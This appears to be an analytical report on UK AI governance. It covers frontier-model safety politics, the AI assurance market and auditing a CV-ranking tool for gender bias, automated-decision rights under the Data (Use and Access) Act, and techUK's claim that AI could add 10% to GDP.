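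Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused at the Labour Party conference to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier LLM there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't address models that companies train abroad and sell in the UK.

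Narayan's written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), was more worried in tone. Narayan said that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their technology. Ministers had been working with the developers and the US government so that the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. It was already testing Gemini 4 Argon, among others. The government was also planning how to respond when AI agents caused serious harm, and considering how companies could report near misses.

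Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later the government tabled an amendment to the same cyber security bill to help it understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a much broader new government clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If that reading is right, the clause would create an upstream power, though one for security.

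MPs wanted considerably more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The government had no statutory right of access to models and no power to halt a deployment or require developers to report incidents. Protection for whistleblowers was insufficient, three years after Holden had asked for clear ways to escalate concerns. The committee proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also acknowledged the main difficulty, that most leading developers are in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

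That difficulty is now central to the government's case. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He rejected compulsory independent testing before release and feared that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

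Reynolds still says that Britain relies on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026), but defends it differently from Holden. Holden argued that many regulators already had the powers they needed, while Reynolds argues that using a new power might backfire. This fear has some basis, because the UK is a much smaller market than the EU and has less leverage over American companies. But it is hard to test, because developers have an interest in encouraging it and ministers would have to legislate to find out whether it is justified.

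The recruitment example would probably turn out much as it would have in 2023, because the autumn's proposals were mostly about cyber attacks and loss of control. Neither an emergency shutdown power nor early access for the institute would make a developer correct a model that ranks women's job applications below men's.

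## AI assurance, data law and the economic case for adoption

AI assurance means testing, auditing, certifying and documenting an AI system so that people who did not build it can judge whether to trust it. An employer buying a recruitment tool, for example, has no recruitment regulator to check it, but can pay someone else to do so. Holden wanted the government to help create a market for assurance. This has probably made more progress than anything else techUK asked for in 2023.

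### What an auditor can and cannot find out

Suppose a company wants software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and asks for an independent audit before signing a contract. The auditor would ask the vendor what the tool is for, what data it was trained on and who checks its output, and would then test the tool.

The simplest test for bias compares how often the tool shortlists different groups. If it picks 90 of 600 men and 40 of 400 women, the rates are 15% and 10%, so a woman's chance is two-thirds of a man's. In 1978 American regulators adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign, and this tool would fail it. British equality law sets no such threshold. A tribunal would consider whether the tool put women at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer could justify that. So auditors have to choose how big a gap is too big, and they might choose differently.

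The gap might also reflect real differences between the applicants. To check, the auditor can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, one a man's and the other a woman's. If the man's version ranks higher, qualifications can't be the reason. But a tool could pass this test and still mark people down for career breaks, which women take more often.

High accuracy can mislead too. Manish Patel gave an example to the committee that later became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. An algorithm seemed to detect breast cancer from MRI images very reliably, but when its developers analysed how it reached its answers, they found it was reading the result already printed in a corner of the scan. A recruitment tool could likewise score well by copying the past decisions of an employer's managers, including their prejudices.

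The auditor also needs a standard to audit against. The best-known one, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. A vendor could deserve certification and still sell a tool that fails the CV test, because the standard does not set a pass mark for individual products.

Even a certificate for the tool itself would show only that one version passed certain tests on certain data. The vendor may later update the model, or the employer may change the settings. If the tool runs on another company's LLM, the auditor may be able to send the LLM questions but not examine how its developer trained it. Florian Ostmann raised the same problem for regulators in evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry.

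### Why Holden wanted an assurance market

Holden brought up assurance only near the end of the January hearing, when Dawn Butler asked what the white paper should contain. One of Holden's four requests was that the government "encourage and oversee the development of an effective AI assurance market". techUK had made the same request, word for word, in *Governance for an AI future* (2022). The paper's other three requests were for tiers of risk, a clear split of responsibilities over an AI system's life, and no duplication of existing rules. In 2023 Holden instead asked for capable regulators, coordination between them, and compatibility with other countries.

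One of two projects Holden pointed MPs to was AI Verify, a testing toolkit from the Singaporean government. Companies could use its technical tests and process checks to show officials directly that they were using AI responsibly. Holden said it was still at an early stage and recommended only that the UK monitor it. The toolkit would make audits cheaper and easier to compare, but companies that run the tests themselves would still be assessing their own systems.

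The other was the AI Standards Hub, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The hub helps organisations find their way through overlapping standards and tells them when they can influence new ones. Holden thought this mattered more now that the UK had left the EU and might have less access to negotiations there.

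Holden also recommended to the peers that assurance cover the whole supply chain. With the recruitment tool, an auditor could run the paired CVs through the underlying LLM, then the vendor's ranking system, and then the version with the employer's settings. If the gap between men and women first appears at the second stage, the vendor probably caused it. Testing only the finished product would not show where the gap began. But all three companies would have to give the auditor access, and the auditor cannot make any of them fix what it finds.

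techUK also had a reason of its own to like this approach. Its 2022 paper argued that rules focused only on developers would place "an undue level of responsibility" on them, since they cannot predict how customers will use a general-purpose system. That is true as far as it goes. But sharing out responsibility works only if developers also pass information down the chain.

### From a position paper to a consortium

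techUK kept working on assurance after the hearings. It helped to launch the government's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques in 2023, a collection of examples of how organisations check their AI. Another techUK paper, *Ethics in Action*, matched assurance methods to the white paper's five principles. In April 2025, about a month before Holden appears to have left, techUK published a paper on the people who do this work inside companies. It found unclear job definitions, no career paths, and no standard training.

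In June 2026 the AI Assurance Consortium launched with the support of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium, and techUK leads its industry advisory group. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium will spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, describing the skills that different assurance roles need, and working out what data and information assurers need from their clients. A professional certification scheme could follow, probably starting with auditors.

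The obvious objection is that the AI assurance market lacks agreed standards, qualified sellers and independence from its customers. techUK more or less agrees on the first two points. Its June statement lists a shortage of people with the right mix of skills, "no agreed competency framework" and no professional body to uphold standards. Ostmann had told the peers in 2023 that certification could save regulators a lot of work, because they could rely on a certificate instead of investigating everything themselves. But he added that they would first have to judge whether a given scheme deserved that reliance, and three years later they still have little basis for doing so.

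Independence is harder, and the consortium's first-year tasks do not address it directly. If the vendor of the recruitment tool chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who fails too many products will lose business. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but company law requires the audit, and a regulator can punish a bad one. AI auditing has no such legal requirement or regulator. A code of ethics would help somewhat, mainly by giving an honest auditor something to cite when a client applies pressure.

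techUK has interests on both sides here. Some of its members build the systems that auditors would examine, and others sell the audits. techUK says the UK market was worth over £1 billion in 2024 and could reach nearly £19 billion by 2035, which would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. This doesn't make techUK wrong about the need for assurance, but it is a reason for someone other than industry to set the pass marks.

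In 2022 techUK had been open to making some assessments compulsory. Its paper said that they should "only be required for AI systems in the high-risk tier", and suggested learning from cyber security, where the law already obliges providers of essential services to assess their risks. This can be read more as a limit on compulsion than a request for it. A year later, in a submission on data law, techUK counted technologies that help with hiring as high-risk. A compulsory assessment of our recruitment tool would therefore be consistent with techUK's position across the two papers, although no such requirement exists.

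Without one, the pressure has to be commercial. techUK reports that investors increasingly ask for evidence of assurance, insurers take it into account, and some buyers write AI governance into their contracts. That could work well for a bank or an NHS trust, but a firm with 40 employees will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

### Automated decisions and the right to a human

Data protection law gives the rejected applicant some protection whether or not anyone has audited the tool. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the UK inherited from the EU, gave people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions had a legal or similarly significant effect, as an automatic rejection for a job usually would. The right did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract, another law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented.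 Where an employer relied on the contract or on consent, the applicant could put their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

The word "solely" was the weak point. If a recruiter glanced at the ranking and clicked "approve", the employer could argue that a human had made the decision. Michael Osborne had warned MPs about this kind of rubber-stamping.

The Conservative government introduced a bill to reform data law in July 2022 and replaced it with a second version in March 2023. techUK's evidence on the second version, *Data Protection and Digital Information No. 2 Bill* (2023), came from its data team, with policy manager Dani Dhiman as the contact, and does not mention Holden. It supported the changes to Article 22, saying people would keep the right to contest automated decisions, but only those with serious or legal consequences. This limit would separate low-risk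 uses, such as personalising a service, from high-risk ones, such as mortgage reviews and hiring.

That description is misleading, because Article 22 already applied only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The bigger change was that the bill generally let an employer leave a significant decision to a machine as long as it provided safeguards, whereas the old rule prohibited this unless one of three exceptions applied. techUK's list of things to improve covered other matters, including cookies, nuisance calls and the reporting of security breaches.

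Another part of the bill would have affected our applicant. A person who suspects unfair treatment can ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. The bill would have let organisations refuse "vexatious" requests or charge for them, and techUK supported this. The burden on organisations was real, as one member had dealt with around 160,000 requests from UK customers. But techUK's examples of bad faith included using a request as a step towards litigation, and a request may be the only way for someone rejected by an algorithm to find out whether they have a case.

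The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. techUK was still asking for data reform that October, in techUK's *Growth Plan* (2024), mainly to help research and public services. The Labour government had its own version ready the same month. It became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. The Act dropped the change on vexatious requests but kept the new default:

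- An employer can now make significant decisions by wholly automated means on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, without needing one of the three old exceptions.
- It must tell people about such decisions, let them respond, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, remain under tighter restrictions.
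- A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means.

The last point is an improvement on the old wording, because clicking "approve" is hardly meaningful. It also leaves a lot to whoever is minister at the time. In 2023, techUK welcomed powers of this kind because they would let the law keep up with technology, and because ministers would have to consult before using them and get Parliament's approval.

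Critics such as the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, argue that the Act moves the burden from the organisation to the individual. An employer used to have to fit its system into an exception before using it, but now the applicant has to notice the decision, understand it and challenge it afterwards. Most people who get an automatic rejection will apply somewhere else instead of challenging it. The safeguards also do little about patterns across decisions. A human reviewer who looks at one woman's CV may reasonably agree that she was not the strongest candidate, and never learn that the tool shortlists women at two-thirds of the rate for men, which only something like the audit would show.

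The reform's supporters also have a point. The old exceptions were awkward for employers, and it was doubtful whether someone who badly wanted a job could freely consent. Some employers probably added a token human to avoid Article 22. If the new rules lead them to disclose that a machine is deciding, and to offer a proper review, some applicants will be better off.

### The claim that AI would add 10% to GDP

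Both the assurance market and the data reforms were meant to encourage companies to adopt AI. Holden began the evidence to MPs by saying that AI "could deliver a 10% increase in UK GDP by the end of ...". Adoption was still at an early stage, with about 30% of businesses in finance and law using some form of AI, compared with 12% in retail and hospitality.

Aaron Bell called the 10% figure "quite a remarkable claim", because it implied an extra 1% of growth a year in a country that had struggled to grow much more than 1.5%. (With compounding, 10% over eight years is about 1.2% a year.) Holden said the figure came from research "conducted on behalf of Government". Bell then asked how much growth AI had already produced, and Holden did not have an answer. At Greg Clark's request, Holden agreed to write a letter on both points.

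The research was very probably *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on UK Employment* (2021), which PwC produced for the business department. The government's summary, on its page *The potential impact of AI on UK employment*, is more cautious than Holden was. It puts the gain at perhaps "as much as 10%", and it includes related technologies such as robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. The study also covered jobs. PwC expected little overall effect on employment in the long run, but net losses in several sectors, including finance, which Holden had named as an AI success, according to Computer Weekly's *AI estimated to provide 10% boost to UK GDP by 2030*.

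techUK later printed a more exact figure. Its 2024 growth plan said that AI could raise GDP by "up to 10.3%" by 2030, and gave as its source the application guide for a government training subsidy. This was a £7.4 million pilot that paid up to half the cost of AI training for small professional services firms, according to DSIT's *Flexible AI Upskilling Fund pilot* (2024). The text that Cyber Exchange's *Flexible AI Upskilling Fund pilot* reposted puts the gain at £232 billion. Both numbers match a study that PwC published in 2017. So techUK was citing the government, which was repeating a consultancy's forecast from five years before ChatGPT.

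PwC estimated that the economy would be 10.3% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, counting from 2017. Spread over thirteen years, that is only about 0.8% a year, which is much less remarkable. But Bell's second question was the better one, because nearly half the period had passed by the time of the hearing and some of the gain should already have been visible.

Bloomberg's *Artificial Intelligence Could Add 10% to U.K. GDP, PwC Says* reports that PwC expected most of the gain to come from consumers buying more, as AI made products more varied, personal and affordable. Holden, by contrast, told MPs that for most techUK members the benefits were productivity and smoother operations. Holden's example was Ocado, the online supermarket, which used an algorithm during the pandemic to work out that dropping bottled water would free enough van space to serve another 6,000 customers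 a week. Many such savings could add up across an economy, but they are not the main source of the 10% gain in PwC's forecast.

Growth since then has given the claim little support. The UK economy grew by about 1% a year from 2023 to 2025, from all causes. If AI had been adding 1.2% a year, the economy would have been shrinking slightly without it, which is possible but hard to believe. If AI has contributed nothing yet, it would need to add about 2.4% a year from now to the end of 2030. techUK's own growth plan cites a far more modest estimate from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, that widespread AI use could raise productivity by half a percentage point by 2028/29. techUK's wording leaves unclear whether this means half a point in total or each year, but even half a point a year is less than half of what Holden's figure implies.

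A late surge is still possible, because models have improved enormously since 2023 and companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. Surveys from 2024 suggest that some companies still had far to go. In one that techUK quotes, 93% of leaders at large companies said they used generative AI across their operations, while only 27% of employees said their company used it. In another, by the British Chambers of Commerce, 43% of businesses had no plans to use AI.

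Even if the forecast comes true, it supports Holden's argument less than it seems to. Holden said the gains would come quickly "if we ensure we get the AI governance and regulatory system right". But a single national total for what AI might add doesn't show how much of it the UK would lose under stricter rules, or gain under lighter ones. To show that, techUK would need to compare countries or sectors with different rules.

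### What the government took up

The next government used an even larger figure. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for ministers, put the potential gain from AI adoption at £400 billion by 2030. That is about 14% of the UK's 2024 GDP, and would be a somewhat smaller share of 2030 GDP if the economy grows.

Holden was still at techUK when the plan came out that January, but the detailed response, *Spending Review Submission* (2025), came from techUK as an organisation. It said many of Clifford's recommendations reflected "priorities we have long championed", and repeated the £400 billion figure. It also cited a longer-range figure of £550 billion by 2035 from Microsoft, a techUK member that sells AI.

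Clifford's recommendations overlap with techUK's positions. He called for more money for regulators' AI skills, investment in new assurance tools, and government-backed tools to check whether AI systems work as their makers claim. He also wanted trade bodies to help businesses adopt AI, a role techUK would welcome.

Clifford proposed a role for the central function that Holden had not. He suggested that if regulators proved too timid, the government could give a central body the power to license trials of AI products that override sector regulations. This would undercut the main argument for sector-led regulation, because the body could set regulators' rules aside instead of helping to apply them consistently.

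techUK thought the plan was only a start. It had already asked for a full AI strategy by the end of 2025, and it now wanted a timetable, funding and measures of success for each recommendation. It had reason to worry about delivery. An earlier scheme to help small firms buy software, Help to Grow: Digital, had an allocation of £296 million, and techUK's submission refers simply to "its failure".

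In January 2026 the UK government announced that techUK and a dozen other organisations were joining a programme to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. A target like this is hard to interpret, since a worker who takes a short online course can count the same as one who trains for a year.

The main results on assurance are the consortium and a new AI Centre for Measurement, in which NPL has a leading role. The consortium's code of ethics and skills framework are due by about the middle of 2027, and certification for auditors would come later. Until then, an employer who wants a recruitment tool checked has to judge for itself whether the auditor is competent.
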